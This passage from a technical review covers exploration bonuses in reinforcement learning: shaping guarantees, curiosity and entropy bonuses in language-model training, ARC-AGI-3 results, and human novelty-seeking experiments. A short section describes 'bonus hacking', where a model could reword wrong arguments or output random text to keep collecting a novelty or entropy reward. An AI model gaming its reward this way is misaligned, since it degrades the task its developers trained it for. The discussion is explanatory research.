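If the fixed model and the set of transitions never changed, these rewards would eventually stop encouraging the agent to look for anything new. The suggested remedy is to update both from time to time. The updates must not happen within an episode, and the set must stay the same until the accuracy levels off. Frequent updates could keep giving the agent new accuracy to gain, which would undermine the guarantee.

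The conversion was tested on a row of eight states, with the reward at the far end and a noisy television near the start. With a large enough weight, the ordinary curiosity bonus reliably led the agent to watch the television and earn almost no reward. The converted bonus helped the agent find the reward sooner than it did without a bonus, and so did each part of the conversion on its own.

The test favoured the conversion because the potential led the agent towards the goal. The researchers had set the fixed model's errors by hand to 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the last four, where the reward was. If the least familiar states were elsewhere, the conversion would still preserve the best policy, but the bonus might slow the agent down.

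### Cancelling the bonus before the episode ends

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extends the conversion that Forbes and colleagues published earlier that year, which deducts the accumulated bonus at the end of each episode. Because later rewards are discounted more, the deduction has to be larger than the bonus it cancels. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 takes a deduction of 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps.

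The extended method, generalized reward matching, can instead deduct each bonus after a fixed delay. Its guarantee holds if each bonus depends only on what the agent has already done and is deducted exactly once. Forbes and colleagues returned to the key-and-door task, where a direct route takes about 36 steps and an episode can last 640. The versions in this table also subtract the average bonus, so that the rewards during an episode are not all positive and the last one is not hugely negative.

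| Bonus | Steps per episode, weight 0.02 | Steps per episode, weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Never cancelled | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Cancelled at the end | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Cancelled after 10 steps | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Cancelled after 1 step | 36.3 | 37.5 |

Cancelling the bonus after one step gave routes as direct as cancelling it after ten, but the agent took longer to learn them. Forbes and colleagues explain that an agent soon learns that a bonus it loses at once is worthless. A longer delay keeps the bonus attractive but makes it harder for the agent to settle on the best route.

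Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling the whole bonus when the episode ends. An agent that finds out where a key is can still use that knowledge in the next episode, so they argue that a potential that measures information should carry over between episodes, as theirs does. Their guarantee is weaker, because the bonus can favour the wrong policy until the potential has nearly stopped rising, whereas Forbes and colleagues' conversion preserves the best policies from the first episode. Their objection is about what a bonus should measure, so it does not affect the proof that cancelling preserves the best policies.

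### Correcting the bonus only when it would change a choice

In 2025, Forbes and colleagues found a practical weakness in their earlier methods through experiments in Montezuma's Revenge. When they cancelled the whole RND bonus at the end of the episode, the agent never scored a point, because episodes are long and the deductions became very large. They ran each version of that method only once, but the result is consistent with the size of the deductions. Cancelling each bonus after one step worked best of the delays they tried, but still scored significantly less than plain RND.

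Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) adjusts the bonus instead of cancelling it, using separate estimates of the task return and the bonus return. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy, ADOPS lowers its bonus just enough to keep it worse overall. If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises its bonus when needed so that the agent does not reject it for lack of a bonus.

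Suppose an agent in the corridor is about to leave the television for the goal. Watching for one more step would lower its task return by 0.0098 and give it a bonus of 0.02. ADOPS cuts that bonus to just under 0.0098, so leaving remains the better choice.

An agent that has already settled on watching forever is harder to correct. Its policy earns no task reward, so watching is no worse than the current policy and keeps its full bonus, which is worth 2 in total. ADOPS raises the value of leaving from 0.98 to 2, which only matches the value of watching. If the agent then leaves even occasionally, its expected task return rises above zero, watching becomes worse than the current policy, and ADOPS cuts the bonus for watching. The proof assumes that the learning algorithm explores enough to find such small improvements.

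In Montezuma's Revenge, every version of ADOPS did better than PIES and the cancelling methods. The best version, which introduced the corrections gradually because value estimates are poor early in training, also beat plain RND (p = 0.038, 20 runs each). These results all come from one game. Forbes and colleagues did not test Lidayan and colleagues' potentials, so it is unclear which approach learns faster.

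### What the guarantees leave out

None of the guarantees limits how long learning takes. The bounded-potential theorem establishes that a step H exists but not when it comes. If an agent first enters a new area after a million steps, the potential may rise again then and increase the bonus's influence. PIES and the cancelling methods all preserve the best policies in theory, but each scored lower in Montezuma's Revenge than RND, which does not preserve them.

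The theorems also describe policies that maximise the shaped return, but a real agent may never find one and can get stuck on a policy that is only better than similar ones. The bounded-potential proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, so when an episode ends early, the designer has to add the shaping rewards that the remaining steps would have given.

Common engineering choices can also break a guarantee. Bahrpeyma examines whether guarantees still hold when a system uses replay buffers (which store old experience for later training), learned value estimates or reward normalisation. Suppose a system divides each reward by a running measure of typical reward size. If that measure doubles between a bonus and its deduction, the deduction cancels only half of the bonus. Bahrpeyma also considers it an open question how fast a shaping reward can change before it makes learning unstable.

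Guarantees about the final policy do not cover harm done during training. If one of the 100 levers wrecked the machine, the potential would still reward the agent for trying it, as it would for any new lever. Lidayan and colleagues warn that a robot with too large a bonus for varied actions might overextend its joints and destroy itself. Their meta-learning theorem does count rewards earned while learning, so the best learning algorithm would avoid such damage if the damage carried a penalty and the initial beliefs included the danger.

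A designer who knows about a danger can also add a penalty that teaches the agent to avoid it before an accident happens. Lidayan and colleagues suggest penalising a driverless car for surprise, to keep it away from erratic drivers. They add that the same penalty could make a driverless taxi take needless detours to avoid Times Square, because the taxi cannot predict the adverts there.

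## Exploration bonuses in the training of language models

Researchers have also added exploration bonuses to the training of language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities for the next token are its policy. Recent work mostly concerns problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, where a program checks the answer or runs the code and rewards the model if the result is correct.

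### How training narrows a model

In GRPO, the most common algorithm for this training, the model attempts each problem several times. The algorithm gives attempt i, with reward r_i, an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Like the agent in the maze, it needs at least one success to start improving.

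Reinforcing successful attempts also makes later attempts more alike. Researchers track this with the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is zero when the model is certain of its next token. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. Its attempts at each problem became more alike and earned similar rewards, so learning stalled. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces such collapses mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, which are the tokens that training reinforces.

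*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared a model in training with the original model, giving both the same number of attempts. The model in training solved new problems faster at first, but eventually it had solved fewer than the original. It also gave fewer distinct answers to problems it had never solved. Those problems gave it no training signal, so the loss of variety had spread from the problems it had solved.

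The usual measure of this loss is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, found that GRPO raises pass@k when k is small but lowers it below the original model's when k is large. The model may still be able to produce the lost solutions. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that the collapse affected how often a model solved a problem more than whether it could solve it at all.

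### Bonuses for surprise and disagreement

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for writing text that it considers improbable. For a response of T tokens, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(o_t | question and earlier tokens)

This is the average surprisal of the response, or the logarithm of its perplexity. Unlike in earlier curiosity methods, the model that makes the prediction is also the one that acts. The total reward is

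r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the task reward, α scales the bonus, κ sets its cap, and the weight ω falls during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, κ is 3 and ω is 1. With the bonus, a correct answer earns at most 1.33 and a wrong one at most −0.67, so the bonus can never make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Dai and colleagues added the cap because they expected that an uncapped bonus could lead to surprising but poor answers.

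The bonus raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6, but the gain depended on withdrawing the bonus. With a constant weight, the model's entropy kept fluctuating and the average score was 48.2, the same as without a bonus. A weight that stayed high early and then dropped abruptly gave the best result. Because the constant bonus did not lower the average score, its effect was weaker than capture.

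Their second bonus is the standard deviation of several estimates of future reward, each trained on a different sample of the model's attempts. Using four estimates raised the average score from 46.5 to 48.5, but using two made almost no difference. The bonus shrank during training, as expected of a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

*Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adapts prediction-error bonuses to whole reasoning attempts. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the method gives the bonus only to incorrect attempts. It adds the bonus after computing the advantages so as not to alter the comparison between right and wrong answers.

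Curiosity bonuses are also used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the task reward comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a weighted bonus to the task reward at each token. The bonus is a forward model's error in predicting the language model's next hidden state, the list of numbers its network computes from the text. It is zero whenever the language model picks its most probable token. On a summarisation task with the model Gemma-2B, the share of distinct word sequences rose from 0.213 to 0.284, and the preference score rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.95. The average similarity in meaning between summaries of the same text fell only from 0.702 to 0.672, so much of the added variety was probably in the wording.

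*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) rewards a chatbot for learning about the user it is talking to. This directs the model's curiosity towards information that could improve its later replies.

### Counting answers and comparing hidden states

Long responses are almost never identical, so a plain count would treat nearly every attempt as new. Dai and colleagues first tried hashing, which counts short codes instead, but most responses fell into the same or neighbouring codes, so the counts hardly distinguished them. *Count Counts* (2025) estimates a pseudo-count with a Coin Flipping Network, which learns to predict random values of +1 or −1, drawn afresh at each visit. The average of n such values has an expected square of 1/n, so a smaller prediction indicates more visits. The method improved on strong baselines on complex reasoning benchmarks.

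Song and colleagues count only final answers. If N is the number of times the model has given answer a to question x, the bonus is

min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

The supply of new states is small, because the original model gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even over many attempts. The bonus helped the model solve more training problems but did not consistently improve test scores. Song and colleagues suspect this was because the model repeatedly returned to wrong answers. One failure shows that an answer is wrong, yet the bonus is still 0.71 on the second visit and 0.5 on the fourth.

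Subtracting a constant from the bonus gave the best test results in most settings. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus for its first three visits and a penalty from the fifth onwards. Another version penalises an attempt according to how many others in the current batch gave the same answer, without counting earlier visits. On unsolved problems it produced 5.4 distinct answers per eight attempts, compared with 4.8 for GRPO, and at the end of training it preserved more of the benefit of repeated attempts.

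Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty in the model's hidden states. They average the hidden states over a response to get a vector h, and give the response a reward of

r + β hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over the group

The second term is large when h points in a direction that few other responses in the group share. Suppose a group has eight responses whose vectors all have length 1, seven of the vectors are identical, the eighth is at right angles to them, and λ is close to zero. The eighth response then earns a bonus of about β and each of the others about β/7. After training with this bonus, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did as well with 80 attempts on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, as a GRPO-trained model did with 256. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) extends the method to tasks without checkable answers and adds an optional "usefulness" bonus, inspired by Schmidhuber's work on compression.

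Tuyls and colleagues recompute Σ for each batch, so the bonus never fades, much like an episodic count. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) uses potential-based shaping to try to make a lasting diversity bonus safe. The usual guarantee for episodes that end requires the final potential to be zero, but these bonuses add up to the diversity of the finished response, so the guarantee may not cover them.

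### What would play the part of the television

Adding a chosen token to a text has only one possible result, so the environment has no source of randomness like the noisy TV. A forward model that receives the chosen token as input, as in Sun and colleagues' method, could in principle learn to predict the next state perfectly. The randomness comes from the language model's own choice of tokens. A perplexity bonus rewards choices the model considered improbable, so random text would keep earning it. If a model chose evenly among 100,000 tokens, its surprisal would stay at 11.5 nats per token however long it trained.

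Endless rewording could have a similar effect. A model could reword the same wrong argument on every attempt and keep earning a bonus for novel text, or for novel hidden states that reflect the wording. A bonus based on counts of final answers doesn't reward rewording, but if any number can be an answer, the model can always write down a new one. To prevent such "bonus hacking", Song and colleagues stop the updates from directly changing the probability of the final answer, so the updates can change only the reasoning that leads to it.

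Tuyls and colleagues found a hint of the first problem when they used their measure to select varied responses from a pool, without any training. This generally took fewer attempts to find a correct answer than random choice did, but not when they had generated the pool at a high temperature, which makes token choices more random. They suspect that incoherent responses looked novel without being correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) addresses a related risk with a penalty that keeps a few very improbable tokens from dominating its curiosity reward.

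### Runaway randomness under an entropy bonus

The clearest measured failure involves an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens, whether or not the resulting text is new. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on

task objective + β × average entropy per token

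Entropy still collapsed early with β = 0.001, but with β = 0.005 it exploded by step 40. At the higher value, the probabilities for the first token became nearly uniform, and the model wrote mostly meaningless strings.

A large vocabulary makes such an explosion in entropy easy. If a model is certain of a token and moves 1% of the probability to one sensible alternative, entropy rises from 0 to 0.056 nats. Spreading the same 1% over 100,000 tokens raises it to 0.17 nats, about three times as much. A response of 5,000 tokens would then contain about 50 mostly meaningless tokens, each of which makes the next token harder to predict.

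Whether this was capture depends on how the training scales the two terms. If the bonus is averaged over the response, fully random text earns at most 0.005 × 11.5, or about 0.06, far less than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Nonsense would then be a failure of learning rather than the best policy. If the bonus is in effect summed over the tokens, a thousand random tokens earn about 58, and nonsense is the best policy. Jiang and colleagues describe the accumulated bonus as growing with the length of the response, which suggests the second case.

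The proposed remedy, SIREN, has three parts. It computes entropy only over the most probable tokens, which excludes the meaningless ones. It applies the bonus only at the positions with the highest entropy, where the choice of token tends to set the direction of the reasoning. It uses a penalty, (H − H₀)², to keep entropy near its value at the start of training, H₀, instead of rewarding ever higher entropy. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

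| Training | Accuracy per attempt | Accuracy by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| No entropy bonus | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| Plain entropy bonus, β = 0.001 | 44.5 | 49.2 |
| SIREN | 46.1 | 54.6 |
| SIREN without the penalty | 30.6 | 44.3 |

Without the penalty, entropy rose too high even with β = 0.0001, so the limit on total entropy mattered more than the choice of tokens and positions.

Verma had a similar experience with the search agent, where a small entropy bonus did not stop the collapse, a large one turned the output into noise, and no constant value in between held entropy steady. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) calls a fixed coefficient "notoriously brittle" and tests a bonus that switches on and off to maintain a target entropy. The paper found that a penalty for moving too far from a reference model was more robust. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) measures entropy over a reduced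 set of tokens and adjusts the coefficient automatically. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) has the designer choose a curve for entropy to follow during training, much as designers schedule learning rates.

High entropy can also fail to improve performance even when the text stays coherent. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes a run in which entropy stayed high and volatile after step 100 while performance levelled off. Nonsense in the output does not by itself show that a bonus caused it. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes short bursts of random tokens that were likely to be reinforced because the responses containing them still reached rewarded answers.

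There is no clear recorded case of a language model being captured by a novelty, count or curiosity bonus. However, the published tests mostly use small open models, and several of the bonuses are capped, given less weight over time or otherwise restricted, so the tests provide little evidence about how a large, permanent bonus would affect a model.

### Exploration without a bonus during play

A trained model can also explore because it has worked out that it needs information. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games launched in March 2026, tests this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists exploration among the four abilities the games measure. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the objective in advance, so it has to try actions, infer the rules and work out what counts as winning.

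No bonus rewards the model for novelty during play, and unnecessary exploration lowers its score. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) points out that the scoring penalises inefficiency quadratically, so a player that needed twice as many actions as the human baseline would get about a quarter of the credit. Exploration is worthwhile only if what it reveals saves more actions than it uses, or makes it possible to finish.

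ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which carried forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9% on one that also preserved its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a special setup.

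GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, which it tracked in its own shorthand. A model that plays this way can stop testing a rule once it has learned it, and can ignore a flickering tile once it has inferred that the flicker is irrelevant to the goal. A prediction-error bonus would keep rewarding attention to that tile as long as the flicker stayed unpredictable.

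The scores show that a model can explore well when nothing rewards it for novelty during play, and the small number of actions suggests that it explored little beyond what the games required. The scores do not show whether OpenAI used an exploration bonus in training.

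## How people behave when novelty leads away from reward

No one sets an exploration bonus in people, but their choices can show whether they act as if they had one. Brain imaging gives some support to Kakade and Dayan's suggestion that dopamine signals include a novelty bonus. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008) reports that a model with higher starting values for new pictures best matched people's choices, and that this extra value correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a brain area involved in reward. Experience corrects a high starting value, so the result does not imply a lasting attraction to novelty. Testing for lasting attraction requires a steady source of novelty in one place and a reward in another.

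### A noisy television for people

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built such a test. Participants saw a picture on a screen with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk took them to another picture. The pictures stood for 61 states, connected in a way that the participants had to discover:

- Six states formed a path. In each, one disk led a step forward and another led to a trap.
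- Two trap states led to themselves, to each other or back to the start of the path.
- Fifty states formed a random region with no reward, which people could enter from the fourth state on the path. Inside it, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to a picture chosen at random from the fifty.
- Three goal states, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, ended the search.

Each participant had to find a goal five times and earned its value each time. They knew the three prizes and had seen the goal pictures. The end of the path almost always led to the same goal, with about a one in 100 million chance of reaching either of the others. The researchers randomly chose whether each person's goal was worth 2, 3 or 4 francs. Of the 57 people analyzed, 21 found the smallest prize, 19 the middle one and 17 the largest.

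After the first search, people with the smallest prize had a reason to look for a better one, while people with the largest had no financial reason to look further. The program made sure everyone saw the random region by linking it to the first disk each person clicked in the fourth state, but any later visits were voluntary.

### Searching without a decline

During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps but were increasingly drawn to the random region. The share of time they spent there was about 14 percentage points higher in the second half of that search than in the first. In the four later searches, people with smaller prizes searched for longer and spent more of their time in the region.

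People with the smallest prize searched for just as long in the fifth search as in the second. The evidence for this is moderate, since the data were 3.7 times as likely if there was no trend as if there was one. Some people who already had the largest prize also went back to the region.

The analysis may understate how long some people wandered. Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded four participants who took more than three times their group's average number of actions, judging that they were probably not paying attention. Three of the four had the largest prize. If they were exploring, the study left out some of its clearest examples of prolonged wandering.

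Poor knowledge of the way back to the goal does not obviously explain why people wandered. After the five searches, the researchers gave participants 13 pictures, 12 from the experiment and one they had not seen before, and asked them to draw the connections. At least 75% drew each link on the route from the traps to the last state before the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route. About 28% connected the path to the one picture from the random region. Half of those had never made that move, so they had apparently worked out how the region was connected. However, some participants may have known the route less well during the second search than when they drew it.

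The random region delayed these people but did not capture them. Their pay did not depend on the number of clicks, so detours did not reduce it, and everyone who finished collected five prizes. In other experiments, people gave up more for novelty or information. According to *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv offered people a familiar option that was rewarded half the time and a new one that, based on earlier experience, would be rewarded only 20% of the time. People chose the new one in more than 40% of trials. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick.

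### Why a novelty-seeker keeps going back

To find out what drew people to the region, Modirshanechi and colleagues modelled them as reinforcement learners with two separate value estimates, one for the prize money and one for an intrinsic reward. The model is more likely to choose an action a in state s when the following sum is higher:

β_ext Q_ext(s, a) + β_int Q_int(s, a)

Here Q_ext is the expected prize money, Q_int is the expected intrinsic reward, and the β terms are their weights. The researchers compared four versions of the model that differed only in intrinsic reward. One rewarded novelty, defined as −log of the share of past steps spent in a state. Another rewarded surprise, defined as −log of the probability of the move that just occurred. A third rewarded information gain, measured by how much that move changed the model's estimated probabilities. The last had no intrinsic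 reward and explored only because its initial values were optimistic.

The researchers fitted each version to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty version was the best model for most people, overall and within each prize group, and information gain came second. The novelty version predicted more than 40% of clicks in the first search and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

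Unlike the 1/√n bonus, this measure of novelty doesn't fade over time, because it depends on how often the agent has seen a state relative to the others. Suppose an agent spends half its steps in the random region, spread evenly over the 50 pictures, and the other half spread evenly over the eight states that make up the path and the traps. Each picture takes up 1% of its steps and has a novelty of 4.6, while each of the other states takes up 6.25% and has a novelty of 2.8. If the agent keeps dividing its time this way, these figures will be the same after a million steps as after a thousand. The difference disappears only if the agent visits all 58 states equally often, which means spending 86% of its steps in the random region.

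An agent that seeks information gain has less and less to learn from a region as it keeps exploring it. The table shows how much of each intrinsic reward the agent gets for one more click on a random disk when earlier clicks on that disk have shown all fifty pictures equally often.

| Intrinsic reward | After 50 clicks on the disk | After 500 clicks on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.6 | 4.6 |
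| Surprise | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Information gain | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

Surprise stays high, as it does with a television that changes channels at random, but information gain falls almost to zero because one more picture hardly changes an estimate based on hundreds of earlier ones.

This contrast takes time to appear, and the experiment was short. The region and its entrance have 101 random disks, and a learner that treats each one separately needs thousands of clicks to try each one fifty times. The median participant took fewer than 100 actions per search after the first. This may help explain why the information-gain version came second and roughly reproduced several patterns in people's behaviour. A learner that realised all the disks worked the same way would lose interest much sooner, and the map drawings suggest that at least some people realised this.

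### How far the model can be trusted

Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their models as tools for summarising data rather than as theories of how the mind works. Each version with an intrinsic reward had 27 adjustable parameters, and the one without had 19. Testing on new participants guards against overfitting, but the comparison can only show which of the four versions is best. The researchers say they cannot confidently claim that the winning version reflects the real process. Because they let the weights vary with the prize, the model could explore more when the prize was small, but it does not independently explain why people did.

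Some of the extra searching was rational. A person who had found 2 francs knew that better prizes existed and could reasonably expect to find them, and the random region was the least explored place to look. That reason weakens as the search goes on. If the 4-franc goal were one more picture in the region, as likely to appear as any other, the chance of missing it on 200 random clicks in a row would be (50/51)^200, or about 2%. But participants didn't know how many pictures there were, so they had reason to keep searching longer than this suggests. The people who already had 4 francs are a clearer test of attraction to novelty, though they also visited the region less often.

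The experiment also differs from a television showing static. Participants chose when to change the picture, and each picture was a distinct image, so the region was more like a television with many channels and a remote control. The researchers compare it to endless scrolling on social media, where people keep looking for new videos despite having more rewarding things to do. The result is evidence against the common belief that people are immune to the noisy-TV problem, but it does not show that they would watch static.

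*Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration*, an earlier version of the paper posted in January 2025, suggests why people might rely on novelty despite this weakness. A person can compute novelty just by tracking how often each state has occurred, whereas computing information gain requires a model of how the states are connected. People may therefore tolerate some distraction in exchange for a simpler calculation.

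Seeking novelty may also suit some tasks better than others. In *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), the same group found that novelty-seeking best explained people's behaviour in a similar task without a random region. They added that seeking uncertainty might make more sense if the task were to draw an accurate map.

In simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, information gain was usually the best guide for discovering every state and learning how the states were connected, while novelty was best for visiting all states evenly. Agents that combined the two came close to the best performance on all three measures and also collected reward well. Other experiments have found that surprise, information gain or learning progress best explains human curiosity. Gruaz and colleagues suggest that these results may differ because the tasks differ.

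### Curiosity as a guide to useful knowledge

Dubey and Griffiths (2020), in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, start from what curiosity ought to do. They imagine an agent that will meet some things again and earn a reward each time it responds correctly. Let p be the probability of meeting a particular thing again, h the number of times the agent has already encountered it, and λ how quickly the agent learns about it. The agent's confidence that it knows the right response is

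c = 1 − e^(−λh)

The value of everything the agent knows is the sum of p × c over all the things it might meet. The agent should explore whatever raises this sum fastest, so its curiosity about each thing should be

pλe^(−λh)

If past encounters don't affect what the agent will meet next, p does not depend on h, and curiosity is highest for completely new things. If familiar things are more likely to return, with p proportional to h, curiosity is highest at h = 1/λ, where confidence is about 63%. Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone in San Francisco, who would normally be more curious about the local weather than about the weather in Kakamega, Kenya, but a job offer in Kakamega could reverse that.

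An experiment tested the idea with 40 trivia questions. Participants rated how confident they were of each answer, and could then reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds. Afterwards they could earn money by answering ten of the questions. One group knew that questions they felt confident about were more likely to come up again, and most often revealed answers they were moderately confident about. The other group knew that every question was equally likely to come up, and most often revealed the answers they were least sure of.

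The questions were the same for both groups, so the difference came from what people expected to need. But participants were preparing for a paid quiz, so they may have sought answers to earn money rather than out of curiosity for its own sake. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately define curiosity broadly enough to cover both motives.

On this account, a person who has the 4-franc prize and knows the way back to it should have little curiosity about the random region, because its pictures are no longer useful. But Dubey and Griffiths allow for mistakes, since people have to estimate how useful something will be. They call British detective shows "the donuts of curiosity" because knowing who committed a real murder nearby would be valuable, and the shows draw on that interest with a fictional murder. New pictures might similarly seem useful because new things often are. This would reconcile the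 theory with the experiment, but the same explanation could cover almost any useless curiosity unless researchers separately measure how useful people expect the information to be.

### When people avoid uncertainty

People do not always approach what they know least about. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, 194 participants explored four tables, each with two decks of coloured cards. On each turn, they chose between two of the tables and turned over a card. They earned nothing while exploring, but were paid in a later test for knowing which deck on each table had more cards of a given colour.

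People usually chose the table they were less sure about. They tended to return to tables they had already seen more, because those were harder to learn. A count-based bonus would have steered them towards the table they had seen less often.

But when they were very unsure about both tables, they chose the one they knew better. This happened when their combined uncertainty was above about 1.28 nats, the level for someone about two-thirds sure of the answer at each table. About a fifth of the choices fell in this range. Choosing the better-known table gave people less information per card, but it went with faster decisions and did not impair their learning. The researchers suggest that this choice saves mental effort.

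This pattern does not hold for everyone or in every task. *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making* (Paunov, L'Hôtellier and colleagues) describes earlier findings that range from seeking uncertainty to indifference and avoidance. People may also avoid information because they fear what they will learn. Dubey and Griffiths note that many people avoid finding out their HIV status even when the test is free and takes no extra effort. Their theory does not explain this, because it values information only for making correct responses possible.

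## Whether an exploration drive outlasts its purpose

Some people who had already found the largest prize still went back to the random region. The RND agent in Montezuma's Revenge kept jumping over skulls after it had collected the rewards it could reliably get. The agent was still earning a bonus, while the experimenters paid people nothing for looking at new pictures. Both cases look like exploration that has outlasted its purpose, but "exploration became an end" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

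### Three senses of a lasting end

The claim that an exploration drive has outlasted its purpose can mean three things. The weakest is that the agent still explores because the bonus is still part of its reward. A stronger claim is that the agent keeps exploring after the bonus is gone, because of habits or value estimates that the bonus built. The strongest is that the agent now seeks novelty for its own sake, so it does this in settings where it never received a bonus and gives up task reward to do so.

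An experimenter can test whether an agent explores only for the bonus by switching the bonus off and continuing to train. If the bonus was the only reason to explore, the agent should stop once it has learned that exploring no longer increases its reward. Training has to continue because reward affects an agent only through the updates it causes. If the network's weights are frozen, the agent will behave the same with the bonus on or off.

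An experimenter can test whether an agent is acting from leftover habit by moving the source of novelty. Suppose an agent has learned to walk to a television in the north room. The experimenter turns off the bonus, then moves the television to the south room or builds a new map. An agent acting from habit goes north, while an agent that seeks new pictures looks for the television.

Raising the reward for leaving a source of novelty tests whether an agent values novelty as an end. In the corridor example, a television that gives a bonus of 0.02 per step is worth 2 with γ = 0.99, so the best policy is to leave once the reward at the goal exceeds about 2.04. With the bonus off, watching is worth nothing, and any reward at the goal should be enough to make the agent leave. If it still chooses new pictures over a goal it knows how to reach, the largest reward it turns down measures how much it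 values novelty.

An agent could still pass this last test for an instrumental reason. If new rooms contained rewards throughout its training, it may have learned to expect rewards in them. The experimenter would have to expose it to enough new rooms without rewards for it to unlearn this. Psychologists have run a version of this test on animals. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that a signal an animal has learned to associate with food stops being rewarding unless food keeps following it, while the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without any such pairing. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food or comfort.

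### What happens when the bonus stops

A habit can outlast its bonus without the agent wanting anything. Suppose the corridor agent's estimate for watching has settled at 2 when the designer removes the bonus. The agent is then in the same position as one that started with an optimistic estimate of 2, and it eventually leaves if it has learned the goal's value. But if it has never left the television, its estimate for leaving may still be zero. After 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for watching has dropped to about 0.00009. That is still above zero, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate keeps watching.

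An agent that knows where the goal is and recalculates its plan from the reward function at every step would leave a source of novelty as soon as the bonus stopped. Some animal behaviour changes this quickly. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When tested after eating, they immediately ran more slowly, without first having to find out that the food was now less rewarding. How quickly behaviour changes after a bonus stops can therefore help to distinguish a stored habit from a plan.

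In the experiments closest to a removal test, researchers trained agents on curiosity alone and then put them in new environments. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game, then ran it on two later levels, both with its policy frozen and with further training on curiosity. The table gives the average distance it covered.

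| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only, then frozen | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million more iterations on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 400 | 12 |
| New level only, longer training | 456 | 42 |

The frozen policy did well on level 3, which is set in daylight like level 1, and badly on level 2, which is set at night. The agent had learned skills that depended on how the game looked. Its poor result on level 2 does not rule out a general preference for novelty, because an agent that cannot make sense of a dark screen could not act on such a preference. The agent received no rewards while its policy was frozen, so its progress on level 3 shows that exploratory behaviour can continue without reward, as expected of any fixed policy.

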